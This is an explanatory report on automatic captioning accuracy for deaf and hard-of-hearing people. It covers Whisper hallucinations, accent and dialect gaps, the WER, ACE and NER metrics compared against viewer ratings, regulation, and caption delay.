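Silence causes some recognizers to hallucinate, producing fluent text when nobody is speaking or adding an invented sentence after a real one. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of these errors. It used interviews from AphasiaBank, an archive of speech from people with aphasia and a comparison group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The 437 speakers retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The team cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023.

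Checking every transcript by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers ran each segment through Whisper twice. When Whisper invented text, it often produced something different each time. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers looked for pairs of transcripts that differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said, then reviewed them by hand. They confirmed invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses any invention that is the same in both transcripts.

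About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violent or sexual content, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or text that sounded like a broadcaster or sent readers to a website. The study did not check whether anyone had been harmed. Many of the inventions would be obvious in a live conversation. For example, when a speaker retelling a story about a cat in a tree said that someone had to call the fire department, the transcript added a "blood-soaked stroller". But another transcript of the same story added "That's my daughter", which a reader could easily believe.

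Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the other speakers. Speakers with aphasia also paused more, and 41% of their audio contained little or no voice, compared with 15% for the others. The researchers suggest that Whisper was turning background noise during the pauses into words. Longer pauses and longer speech were both associated with more invented text in a statistical model that adjusted for age, education and other differences. But the link with pauses was modest. Among speakers with aphasia, silence made up 42.4% of the audio in segments with invented text and 40.6% in those without.

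These results come from a 2023 version of Whisper transcribing finished recordings. When the researchers retested the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI invented nothing comparable on the same segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the set excluded any segment on which only another service failed.

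Later work has found the problem in other companies' models. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR produced text for between 25% and 29% of files containing only noise. Whisper's large-v3 version did worse in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), producing words for 62% of silent clips and 90% of clips of other sounds without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study that put the rate for audio without speech at 40%. These rates depend on the sounds tested and on whether a lone full stop counts as text. They can't be compared with the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper*, which is a share of segments containing speech.

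Researchers have tried several ways to stop models from inventing words. One is to train the model to produce no text when nobody speaks, but this can also make it miss real speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper trained this way produced words on only 17% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it also produced nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated the same words.

Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on clips without speech and on synthetic voices speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The number of silent clips with invented words fell from 26 of 42 to 1, and the model got better at recognizing those phrases when they were spoken. It still produced words on 48% of real recordings without speech, and became less accurate across 58 languages. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden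 Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted signals inside the model as it ran, which cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

A developer can also put a speech detector in front of the recognizer to remove silent audio. Without one, Mansoor and colleagues' copy of Whisper produced text on six of ten clips without speech, mostly a stray full stop or "so". Adding a detector called Silero reduced this to none, but it also removed quiet speech, and WER on whispered messages rose from 10% to 51%. A different detector, TEN, left whispers almost untouched, but Whisper still produced text on two of the clips without speech.

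OpenAI's service for finished recordings produced text on all ten of those clips, while its live version produced no text on any of them. That's encouraging for people who read live captions, but ten clips are too few to show that the live version rarely invents text.

### Accents, dialects and deaf speakers' voices

All 11 services in the lecture test were less accurate for people speaking English as a second language, even though Kuhn and colleagues had checked that these speakers were easy to understand. Strong accents cause bigger problems. Whisper Large had a WER of 38% on Nepali-accented English, compared with a published 3% on LibriSpeech, according to *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026). The two sets of recordings differ in other ways, so the accent may not explain the whole gap. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) found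 that Whisper had a WER of 3.64% on a standard set of recordings and a higher one on speech from northeast and southeast Scotland. Some of the difference may come from how people transcribed the Scottish speech.

In Arabic, accuracy can depend heavily on dialect. With default settings, the live systems tested by Mansoor and colleagues had error rates of 3–14% on Modern Standard Arabic, 28–39% on Saudi Arabic and 49–62% on Emirati Arabic. Each set had only 20 clips, and Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of the counted errors may be acceptable spellings. Still, switching systems would not have helped much, because all 11 failed on at least half of the Emirati clips.

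Captions can lose whole sentences when a speaker mixes languages. When Mansoor and colleagues joined clips of English to clips of another language and set the systems to expect only English, Gemini, Deepgram and one version of Whisper lost the other language in 86–99% of the recordings. Selecting both languages cut this to 33–46%. Whisper sometimes replaced the missing part with an English translation, which would look normal to a reader who didn't know the speaker had changed languages.

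Deaf people's speech is among the hardest for the software to recognize. This affects deaf readers too, since they may need captions to follow a deaf colleague who speaks. In a study from 2016 and 2017, *Deaf, Hard of Hearing, and Hearing Perspectives on Using Automatic Speech Recognition*, WER on deaf speech was about 78%. *Towards More Robust Speech Interactions for Deaf and Hard of Hearing Users* found a WER of 70% for Google's recognizer. People hired online to transcribe deaf speakers also had difficulty, averaging 54%.

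*EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) reports a WER of 53%, which roughly halved after the software was adapted to individual speakers. The studies used different speakers, so the difference between 78% and 53% does not measure progress. A longer paper on the same system, also called *EvolveCaptions* (2025), attributes the errors to training data that consists mostly of fluent speech from people without disabilities. Deaf speakers can differ from those people, and from one another, in rhythm and articulation.

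### Why an average hides who gets the errors

Suppose ten people each say the same number of words in a meeting. The captions have a WER of 5% for nine of them and 53% for the tenth, who is deaf. The average is (9 × 5 + 53) / 10 = 9.8%. It would be the same if everyone had a WER of 9.8%, but in this meeting a caption reader could follow nine people well and would lose most of what the tenth said.

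In the tests with whispered speech, AssemblyAI's newer system had an average WER of 8.1% across the 107 speakers. Seventeen of them had a WER of 20% or more, so the other 90 must have averaged less than about 6%. A company could truthfully advertise the 8.1%, but it would be too low for the 17 speakers and too high for the rest as a group. Buyers would learn more if companies published the share of speakers whose WER is above some limit, as Mansoor and colleagues did.

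The speakers with high error rates also probably come disproportionately from certain groups. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which recognizers made almost twice as many errors on Black American speakers as on white ones. They also cite figures from Speechmatics, which found the fewest errors for speakers aged 28 to 36 and the most for those aged 60 to 81. Hearing loss becomes more common with age, so many people who rely on captions often talk to spouses and friends in the older group. Children's speech is also difficult to transcribe. In *Automated Speech Intelligibility Assessment Using AI-Based Transcription in Children*, software had a WER of 20.5% on children with normal hearing, slightly worse than three untrained adult listeners.

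Because some voices are harder to caption than others, a caption reader may miss the same person's words every week. Someone whose captions are poor only for their manager could be worse off than someone whose captions are mediocre for everybody. Errors can also cluster in time. Mansoor and colleagues point out that an error rate of 9% over eleven sentences could mean one wrong word in each sentence or one whole sentence missing.

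### What happens after the text appears

Tests on recordings assess only the text the software produces, so they can't show whether a reader noticed an error, understood the speaker anyway or acted on the wrong words. Mansoor and colleagues also scored only final text, so they did not count errors in provisional captions.

Two systems with similar scores may mislead readers to different degrees, because WER does not show where in a message the errors fall. On the 16 whispered messages, AssemblyAI's newer system had a WER of 30.5% and Zoom's had 34.7%. AssemblyAI's cut off the last three or more words of four messages, while Zoom's did this to none. A caption that loses its ending can still look complete, as in the example of the nurse's warning about the sedative.

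## Error scores tested against deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers' ratings

A useful accuracy score should rank captions in roughly the same order as the people who read them. WER may not do this because it only counts wrong words. Automated Caption Evaluation (ACE), which software calculates, and NER, which relies on trained assessors, give more weight to errors that damage the meaning. Researchers have tested all three scores by asking deaf and hard-of-hearing people to rate captions, then checking whether the captions with better scores got better ratings.

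### How ACE and ACE2 weight an error

*Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2017) presents ACE, an error score designed for automatic captions in one-to-one meetings at work, where a professional captioner is unlikely to be available. ACE combines two numbers for each error.

The first is how hard the spoken word was to predict from the words around it. A reader can fill in "dog" in "The ___ was barking at the mail-man" but can't fill in the day in "The meeting is scheduled on ___", so an error in the day does more harm. The researchers had reason to think this matters especially for deaf readers, because in eye-tracking research they cite, deaf readers looked directly at only about 30% of the words in a text and tended to skip short, common and predictable ones.

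To estimate predictability, the software lists the 20 most likely words for the gap, using statistics from recorded conversations and talks. It then calculates the entropy of the list, which is low when one word is much more likely than the rest and high when many words are about equally likely.

The second number is how far the caption's word is in meaning from the spoken one. The researchers measured this with word2vec, a Google tool that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. "Request" is close to "requested", while "launch" is far from "college". Both numbers run roughly from 0 to 1, and ACE combines them like this:

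impact of an error = 0.65 × unpredictability + 0.35 × distance in meaning

The weights came from a comprehension test in *Effect of Speech Recognition Errors on Text Understandability*. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2016) had asked 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to read passages containing recognition errors and answer questions about them. The weights 0.65 and 0.35 best predicted which errors led to wrong answers. However, the best of several models in the 2016 study predicted this correctly only 62% of the time.

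The score for a whole sentence depends mainly on its worst error:

ACE = largest impact / (log N − log n)

Here N is the number of words spoken and n is the number of errors. A longer sentence lowers the score, because the reader has more context to work with, and more errors raise it. A score of zero is perfect, and there is no upper limit.

One of the researchers' examples is a 20-word sentence about sending information to "the lead recruiter for each of those teams". One caption turned "lead recruiter" into "relief worker" and "teams" into "chains", and left out two other words. Another left out five short words, such as "on" and "we". Both captions had a WER of 25%, but the first had an ACE score of 0.65 and the second only 0.28.

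ACE is weaker on some of the errors most likely to mislead. A missing word has no replacement to compare it with, so ACE sets the distance at 0.05 per letter of the missing word. "Not" and "the" therefore both get 0.15, and losing "not" counts for more only if it was harder to predict. Tools like word2vec also tend to place words used in similar sentences close together, even opposites or different numbers, so ACE may treat "fifty" in place of "fifteen" as a small change of meaning.

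Kafle and Huenerfauth (2019) described ACE2, a revised version of ACE, in *Predicting the Understandability of Imperfect English Captions*. ACE2 uses a neural language model to estimate how important each word is, and it treats an error as also affecting the words next to it. For example, if a caption turns "kitchen area" into "kitten area", "area" also becomes harder to understand.

### How NER works

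For NER, an assessor compares the captions with the recording and grades each error. The letters stand for number, edition and recognition:

NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the captions. E is the total deduction for edition errors, where the captions lose part of the meaning by omitting or rephrasing something. R is the total deduction for recognition errors, such as "flour" for "flower". In the original European version, the deduction is 0.25 for a minor error, 0.5 for a standard error and 1 for a serious error. A perfect score is 100, and the pass mark is 98. NER also covers punctuation, speaker names and descriptions of sounds, which WER and ACE2 leave out.

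Suppose a local news presenter says, "The ferry will not stop at the island this Sunday, and the last boat home on Saturday leaves at six o'clock." The table scores two possible captions for this 21-word sentence, each with two errors.

| Caption | WER | NER |
|---|---|---|
| The fairy will stop at the island this Sunday, and the last boat home on Saturday leaves at six o'clock. | 2 / 21 = 9.5% | (20 − 1.25) / 20 × 100 = 93.75 |
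| A ferry will not stop at the island this Sunday, and the last boat home Saturday leaves at six o'clock. | 2 / 21 = 9.5% | (20 − 0.5) / 20 × 100 = 97.5 |

The first caption has a serious error (the missing "not") and a minor one ("fairy"). The second has two minor errors. Neither reaches 98, but a single sentence is too short for a fair test, and assessors normally grade much longer passages.

ACE2 would probably penalize the first caption mostly for "fairy". "Ferry" is the subject of the sentence, nothing before it makes it predictable, and its meaning is very different from that of "fairy". The error would also count against the words next to it. Yet most readers would work out the right word when they reached "boat". The penalty for the missing "not" is harder to predict. The language model might rate the word as important, but if ACE2 handles missing words as ACE did, the change in meaning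 would add little to the penalty. ACE2 might then penalize the missing "not" less than "fairy", even though the missing word could leave a visitor stranded on the island.

NER handles this sentence better, but its pass mark is less strict than it looks. A score of 98 allows two points of deductions per 100 words, which could be eight minor errors or two serious ones. At 150 words a minute, captions could contain three serious errors a minute and still pass if they had no other mistakes. This is unlikely because real captions have mostly minor errors, but the pass mark limits only the total deduction and sets no separate limit on misleading errors.

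### The first tests of ACE

To test ACE, Kafle and Huenerfauth showed 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people 45 pairs of captions for sentences from a staged business meeting. They ran the recording through a deliberately weak recognizer to collect realistic mistakes, then chose which mistakes to put in each caption. The two captions in a pair had the same WER, but one had a much better ACE score. The correct text appeared at the top of the screen, and participants rated each caption on a ten-level scale from "useless" to "useful".

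Participants preferred the captions with better ACE scores, typically by 2.5 points. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with ACE but only 0.11 with WER, where 1 would mean the score predicted the ratings perfectly and 0 would mean it didn't help predict them.

WER could hardly have predicted viewers' ratings in this test, because it was identical within each pair and ranged only from 25% to 30% across all of them, whereas the researchers had picked the captions to differ in ACE. The results are good evidence that ACE reflects differences that WER misses, but they can't show whether WER would distinguish a caption with 5% of its words wrong from one with 40% wrong.

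On the same set of ratings, ACE2 had a correlation of 0.87. Kafle and Huenerfauth then tested both versions by asking 12 people to rate 60 new captions from Google's, IBM's and Carnegie Mellon's recognizers. The correlations fell to 0.55 for ACE2 and 0.39 for ACE. These lower figures probably better indicate how the scores would perform elsewhere, although 12 people is a small group.

### Television viewers in 2024

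ACE came from work on meetings, and it was unclear whether it would suit television. In *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024), Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues tested it on television captions. They work at Gallaudet University in Washington, which mainly serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students.

In a pilot study, 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched 20 clips without sound. Sixteen clips had their original live captions, and four had professional captions made afterwards that were about 99% accurate. The live captions averaged 3.1 out of 7 for quality, and the professional ones only 5.3. Participants reported errors in every clip, and for two of the four professionally captioned clips, half the participants did. Some were presumably rejecting correct text or counting something other than a wrong word as an error.

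In the main study, 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and 17 hearing people each watched 24 clips, this time with sound. The researchers removed the delay from the live captions so that it would not affect the ratings. They showed captions in two styles, "roll-up", where lines scroll upwards, and "pop-on", where a block of text appears all at once. They tested WER, ACE, ACE2 and a version of WER with weights based on a survey by Apone and colleagues, which asked viewers how serious different errors were.

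The correlations below are negative because a lower score means fewer or less harmful errors.

| Score | Pop-on captions | Roll-up captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Weighted WER | −0.41 | −0.52 |
| ACE | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.53 |

ACE2 predicted viewers' ratings best but still left most of the variation in them unexplained. Weighting the errors by hand made little difference, since WER and weighted WER ranked the clips almost identically (correlation 0.96).

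Some clips' ratings differed greatly from what their error scores would suggest. One news clip had a WER of 52%, yet viewers gave it 5.4 in the pop-on style and 4.6 in the roll-up style. Another clip from the same channel had a WER of 22% but got only 2.4 and 1.2. Some of this must be noise. With 71 people and 216 combinations of clip, caption source and style, each average came from about eight viewers. More viewers per clip would probably have produced stronger correlations.

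Participants also took an English test, and their scores had little relation to their caption ratings. But nearly all considered their English good, so the study provides little evidence about less confident readers.

Hearing viewers complained more about errors in the live captions than deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers did, relative to their opinion of the professional captions. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues conclude that people who listen notice errors more easily, which fits Apone and colleagues' survey. If people who can't hear the sound miss some errors, their ratings won't reflect those errors.

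As far as the researchers knew, none of the shows they used had automatic captions. Their next study included them.

### The 2026 study of automatic and broadcast captions

In a much larger study by Thompson and colleagues, also at Gallaudet, 216 participants rated 70 clips recorded from live television, including news, financial programs, sports, talk shows and competitions. Most clips lasted less than a minute, and none lasted more than two. Each participant watched 16 clips, and 86 people came back to watch another 16, so the study collected 4,832 ratings of caption quality and the same number of ratings of understanding.

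The researchers prepared four versions of each clip. Two had the captions from the original television broadcast, most of them probably produced by humans, and two had automatic captions from AppTek, a company that supplies American broadcasters. For each source, one version matched the captions to the sound and the other had a realistic delay. The broadcast captions kept their original delay, which averaged 8.5 seconds, and the automatic captions had a delay of about two seconds.

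Participants could turn the sound on or off, replay clips, and change the captions' size, color and position. After each clip, they rated the captions' quality and how much they had understood, both from 1 to 7.

| Captions | Quality | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Television, no delay | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Television, broadcast delay | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic, no delay | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Automatic, two-second delay | 4.81 | 5.49 |

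When the captions had no delay, viewers rated the quality of the two sources about equally, and the 0.1-point difference could be due to chance. With realistic delays, they rated the automatic captions more than a point higher.

That result conflicts with an earlier judgment by Romero-Fresco and Fresno, who thought automatic captions gave viewers a significantly worse experience than human captions, even when the automatic ones reached the NER pass mark. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the poor reputation of automatic captions may partly come from older software. But they tested only one company's product, and their television captions may have been worse than the best human work. Transmission can also add errors after captions leave the captioner.

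### What delay cost

Delay took 1.43 points off the quality of the television captions and 0.39 off the automatic ones. Dividing by the average delay gives about 0.17 points a second for television captions and 0.20 for automatic captions. These similar rates suggest that viewers objected mainly to the length of the wait and less to the source of the captions. The calculation assumes that each extra second does equal harm, which may not be true. Within the television captions, clips with longer delays lost more points, with a correlation of −0.55.

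Viewers' ratings of their understanding fell less than their ratings of quality did, by 0.91 points for television captions and 0.21 for automatic ones. Viewers may have found late captions annoying but still followed much of the program. They may also have overestimated how much they followed.

Hard-of-hearing viewers disliked delay the most, rating delayed television captions about two points lower than the same captions without delay. Hearing viewers were also more sensitive to delay than deaf viewers, probably because both groups were more likely to have the sound on and notice that the captions lagged behind it. One participant described giving up on late captions and concentrating on what they could hear, although they knew it was unreliable. Another saw people cheering, tried to work out why, and forgot everything else in the clip.

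Some participants preferred captions with mistakes to late captions, as long as no large chunk was missing. That preference is reasonable for a game show, but it is weak evidence of what they would want from captions of a conversation with their doctor.

When there was no delay, participants under 35, who had grown up with automatic captions, liked them more than older participants did. This difference was less noticeable when the captions were delayed.

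### Why no score was neutral

Advocates for deaf and hard-of-hearing Americans want any official caption score to be technology-neutral, meaning equally fair to human and automatic captions. Thompson and colleagues take this to mean that if viewers think two sources are equally good, the score should give them about the same average. It should also distinguish better captions from worse ones equally well within each source.

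All three scores failed the first requirement. The averages below are for captions without delay. Lower is better for WER and ACE2, and higher is better for NER.

| Measure | Television captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' quality rating | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| WER | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| ACE2 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| NER | 95.28 | 94.34 |
| Clips with an NER score of 98 or more | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |

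WER was about twice as high for television captions as for automatic ones, although viewers saw almost no difference in quality. This is probably because human captioners shorten what people say, and WER counts every dropped word as an error. The automatic captions also scored better on ACE2, though by a smaller margin, while the television captions scored slightly better on NER. The NER assessors followed American style rules from 2008, which reflect stenographers' habits, and they took many points off the automatic captions for missing speaker names, wrong punctuation and wrong descriptions of sounds. Viewers penalized these errors less heavily.

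Captions could score poorly on WER but well on NER, or the reverse. In one news clip, the television captions had a WER of 26.6% but passed NER with 98.85. In a clip from a competition show, the automatic captions had a WER of only 10% but failed NER with 88.

The scores also failed the second requirement, because their correlations with viewers' ratings were much weaker for automatic captions.

| Score | Television captions | Automatic captions |
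|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Squaring a score's correlation with viewers' ratings gives the share of the variation in ratings that the score accounts for. WER accounted for about 47% of the variation in average rating between clips with television captions, but only 15% between clips with automatic captions. ACE2 did worst on automatic captions, even though Kafle and Huenerfauth designed it for them.

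Part of the drop may be statistical, because the automatic captions varied less in WER than the television captions did, and a narrower range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. A standard correction for this changes WER's correlation from −0.39 to about −0.51, which is still much weaker than −0.69. The effect can't explain the result for NER, because NER scores varied slightly more among the automatic captions. Something else about automatic captions must have influenced viewers' ratings, and none of the scores measured it well.

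Ratings also varied by type of program. On financial programs, viewers strongly preferred automatic captions, which had an average WER of 9.8%, to television captions, which had an average of 44.6%. Viewers gave captions on sports low ratings, but none of the three scores showed a corresponding pattern. Perhaps the ratings were low because captions compete with the action for viewers' attention, which would be a problem even if every word were right.

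### What viewers' ratings can miss

The finding that no score was neutral depends on treating viewers' ratings as the correct answer. Thompson and colleagues chose this standard because they think the experience of deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers should define quality. This makes sense for enjoyment and comfort, but less sense for errors that viewers can't see.

Thompson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between viewers' ratings of caption quality and of their own understanding. Good captions may help people understand, or people may judge their understanding by how good the captions look. A viewer misled by the ferry caption would have no reason to lower either rating. A quiz on the clips' content could have distinguished between the two explanations.

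Large deletions were among the most common errors in the television captions, and a viewer without sound may not notice them. Viewers may therefore have rated those captions too generously, in which case it was partly justified that they had worse WER scores than the automatic ones. Hard-of-hearing and hearing viewers, who were more likely to be listening, favored automatic captions more strongly than deaf viewers did, which fits this explanation. But people who listen also mind delay more, which could explain some of that preference. A better test would use only captions without delay and compare the ratings of people who had the sound on with those of people who had it off.

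The 2017 experiment avoided the problem of hidden errors by showing participants the correct text, so they could see when a word was missing. That made their ratings better informed but less realistic, since caption users never see the correct text. Of these studies, only the 2016 comprehension test checked what readers had understood, and it used written passages instead of live captions.

The clips also limit what the ratings can show about risk. Misreading a joke on a talk show does the viewer no harm, so people had little reason to distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. The researchers removed clips on heated political and religious topics and any with text garbled in transmission. Hard-of-hearing people and people who don't sign were underrepresented among the viewers.

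### Should regulators set a target?

Thompson and colleagues warn against writing any of these scores into American regulations without great care. They worry about "value capture", in which people start by using a number as a rough guide to quality and end up pursuing it for its own sake. A single target would also ignore how much viewers differ. For many clips, ratings had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 to 2 points on the seven-point scale, so captions that satisfied one viewer often annoyed another.

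These results show how a target for either score could go wrong. A broadcaster required to lower its WER could roughly halve it, from 33.8% to 17.2% on these clips, by replacing its human captioners with software. Judging by the ratings of captions shown without delay, viewers would see almost no improvement in the text. A broadcaster required to raise its NER score might spend money on punctuation and speaker labels for automatic captions. Speaker labels can prevent real misunderstandings, but the broadcaster could gain the same number of points without correcting any wrong doses or dates.

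Regulators still need a measurable standard. The US Federal Communications Commission expects television captions to be accurate, complete, in time with the sound and well placed on the screen, but it has not set a numerical score. Viewers who complain about poor captions therefore have no agreed threshold to cite, and broadcasters can choose whichever measure makes their captions look best. Some broadcasters already argue that their automatic captions are at least as accurate as human ones, which could well be true if accuracy is measured by WER but probably isn't if it is measured by NER.

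Other countries have accepted the drawbacks of a fixed target, and the UK and Canada have both adopted NER. Canada first tried a target based on WER, but according to Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, live broadcasts soon proved unable to meet it, and the regulator withdrew the rule in 2016.

A limit on delay would be easier to defend than any of the accuracy scores, because anyone with a recording can measure delay in seconds and viewers clearly dislike it. Thompson and colleagues call it a "low-hanging fruit" and recommend checking every step between the captioner and the viewer's screen for avoidable delay. But a strict limit would favor software over human captioners and could encourage companies to show words before the software has finalized them.

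For the longer term, the researchers suggest judging captions by how completely they record the speech and sounds in a program. Viewers' own devices could then shorten or rearrange the text, which would suit individual preferences better than one version for everyone but would need new technical standards.

Regulators could instead set a separate limit on serious errors, which are the most likely to mislead. But serious errors are rare. If captions contain three every ten minutes, an assessor would have to check more than five hours of television to estimate the rate to within about 20%, and doing that by hand for every channel would be expensive. Language models might make it affordable, since Thompson and colleagues cite research in which models trained to grade NER errors agreed substantially with human assessors. A regulator would first need to know how well the models agree with human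 assessors on serious errors.

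## Experiments on delay and on text that changes while it is read

Captioning software can wait for more of a sentence before showing words, or show them sooner and correct some of them on the screen. Late captions can make a reader fall behind in a conversation, and captions that keep changing are tiring to read. Researchers have studied both problems mostly by asking people to rate captioned videos.

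### Where the delay comes from

Five things delay an automatic caption. Developers can shorten each of them, usually at some cost.

| Part of the delay | Why it happens | How to shorten it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio buffering | The software collects a chunk of sound before processing it | Use smaller chunks | More words cut in half, so more errors |
| Waiting for context | Later words help to identify earlier ones | Use less lookahead | More errors |
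| Network | Sound travels to a server and text comes back | Run the recognizer on the phone | Usually a smaller, less accurate model |
| Punctuation | The end of a sentence is often clear only from what follows | Guess at once | More revisions |
| Display | Some apps hold text until a line or segment is complete | Show each word immediately | Text that changes while people read it |

With 0.75-second chunks, the time needed to fill a chunk delays each word by about 0.4 seconds on average, and each chunk of lookahead adds another 0.75 seconds. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the first chunk of lookahead removed far more errors than the second, so a short delay provides most of the benefit.

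Punctuation and display may take longer than recognizing the words. Thompson and colleagues gave their automatic captions a two-second delay because they considered it typical of live captions with proper punctuation. W3C's *Synchronization Accessibility User Requirements* (2023), a report from the body that sets web standards, cites a 2020 test in which Google's service produced the correct word 0.76 seconds after someone said it. The two figures describe different systems, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much time punctuation and display add. Showing text in blocks is especially slow because the first word can't appear until the last is ready. At 150 words a minute, this delays the first word of an eight-word block by 2.8 seconds.

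Some of the delay can be avoided without losing accuracy. Recognizers normally wait for a silence before they finalize a line. But an app can make the recognizer finalize immediately if a signal, such as the release of a push-to-talk button, shows that the speaker has finished, according to *partial vs final results*, a help page from the speech recognition company Soniox.

### Losing a turn in a conversation

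Hearing people usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, as Stivers and colleagues (2009) found in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*. Captions often take longer than that to appear.

Suppose a manager in a meeting asks, "Can we move the launch to Thursday?" Everyone speaks at 150 words a minute and starts 0.2 seconds after the previous person stops. A deaf colleague who is busy on Thursday is reading captions that run two seconds late. After the last word appears, the colleague needs half a second to read it and another 0.2 seconds to start answering.

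| Seconds after the question | In the meeting | Latest words on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The manager stops speaking | "Can we" |
| 0.2 | Ana starts to answer, "Fine by me" | "Can we" |
| 1.4 | Ana stops speaking | "Can we move the launch" |
| 1.6 | The manager starts to reply, "Good, Thursday it is" | "Can we move the launch to" |
| 2.0 | The manager is still speaking | "Can we move the launch to Thursday?" |
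| 2.7 | The deaf colleague starts to object, over the manager's voice | "Fine" |
| 5.2 | The manager is on the next item | "Good, Thursday it is" |

Every caption was correct, but the group settled the date before the colleague could object. Someone who waits for a pause before speaking would find it even harder to join in, because the captions show each pause two seconds after it has ended.

With Google's delay of 0.76 seconds, the colleague could start at about 1.5 seconds, just after Ana finished and just before the manager spoke. With the average delay of 4.2 seconds that W3C gives for human captioners, the colleague would start at 4.9 seconds, 1.5 seconds after the manager began the next item. Real meetings are less regular, and a considerate manager might look around the table before moving on. In a conversation between two people, nobody else can take the turn, so the delay is more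 likely to cause an awkward pause.

Television viewers don't have to reply to what they read, but they may still find it hard to connect late captions with the picture. Broadcasters can reduce the delay in ways that don't work for conversation. *Ameliorating the quality issues in live subtitling* (Lambourne, 2017) describes a trial in which captioners received the sound before the broadcaster encoded it for transmission. *Understanding the Diverse Needs of Subtitle Users* (Armstrong, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that using the presenter's script for news captions can remove the delay altogether. This isn't possible for live interviews or everyday conversation, which have no script.

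### Fast captions or corrected captions?

In 2013, the BBC published a test of whether shorter delays or fewer errors did more to improve live captions. The participants used captions regularly, but the researchers did not ask about their hearing. W3C reports that shortening the delay improved ratings more for people watching with the sound on than for those watching without it. Reducing wrong words significantly improved ratings only among people watching without sound.

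Viewers who can hear the speech can ignore a caption that reads "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", but they have to remember several seconds of speech to match it to late captions. Viewers without sound have less to match the captions to, but they can't recover a wrong word by listening.

Average ratings can hide this difference. The BBC also ran two surveys of about 5,000 television viewers each, and Armstrong and colleagues report that around 90% of caption users had the sound on. Some of them had no hearing difficulties. A broadcaster who averaged everyone's opinions would probably conclude that delay was the bigger problem, even if the roughly 10% who watched without sound needed accuracy more.

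Delay may also make errors harder to catch. Lambourne describes a small, informal survey in which some hard-of-hearing viewers turned off the sound because late captions confused them. A participant in Thompson and colleagues' study described doing this too. People who mute the sound can't hear when a caption is wrong, so a shorter delay might help them catch more errors by letting them leave the sound on, even if the captions were no more accurate.

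In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in focus groups in Germany watched a ten-minute animated science video in four parts, with caption error rates of about 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%. They found the captions with the two lower error rates significantly easier to understand than those with 10%. When asked to rate the importance of different caption qualities from 1 to 7, they gave accuracy an average of 6.2, word-for-word text 5.6 and short delay 5.4.

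Thompson and colleagues say this study showed that DHH users preferred verbatim captions with a short delay to edited captions with a longer one. The focus groups clearly preferred verbatim text and short delays, but the experiment varied only the error rate, so nobody had to choose between fast verbatim captions and slower edited ones. Participants also rated accuracy higher on average than short delay, so some might have accepted a slightly later caption with fewer mistakes.

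Participants disagreed about delay. At least half gave short delay the maximum score of 7, but the overall average was 5.4, so the others must have averaged less than 4. They may have disagreed because some relied entirely on captions and others combined them with hearing, but Kuhn and colleagues did not report separate ratings for the two groups.

The same project tested whether a much longer delay would help people correct automatic captions. Hearing volunteers worked in groups of three. In some groups, the second and third editors heard the sound 10 and 20 seconds late so that they could catch mistakes the first had missed. Their captions had a WER of 6.5%, compared with 6.2% for groups in which everyone heard the sound at the same time. The extra delay did not appear to improve accuracy, though each arrangement had only five groups.

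Another BBC study casts doubt on the argument that captions should be edited because people may not be able to read as fast as others talk. DHH viewers watched clips at different speeds and, on average, considered 171 to 177 words a minute a good rate and 227 to 242 too fast, depending on the caption style. Hearing people who watched without captions gave similar figures for speech, 170 and 219. Readers therefore seemed to manage verbatim captions about as well as listeners managed the speech. However, Lambourne points out that the captions had no delay and that the study did not include people whose first language was a sign language.

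### Why captions flicker, and how to measure it

*Modeling and improving text stability in live captions* (Bahirwani and Xu, 2023) uses "flicker" to mean changes to text already on the screen. These include changes to words and punctuation, as in Amazon's rainforest sentence, and changes to layout. An extra word mid-sentence can push later words onto the next line, so the reader has to find their place again.

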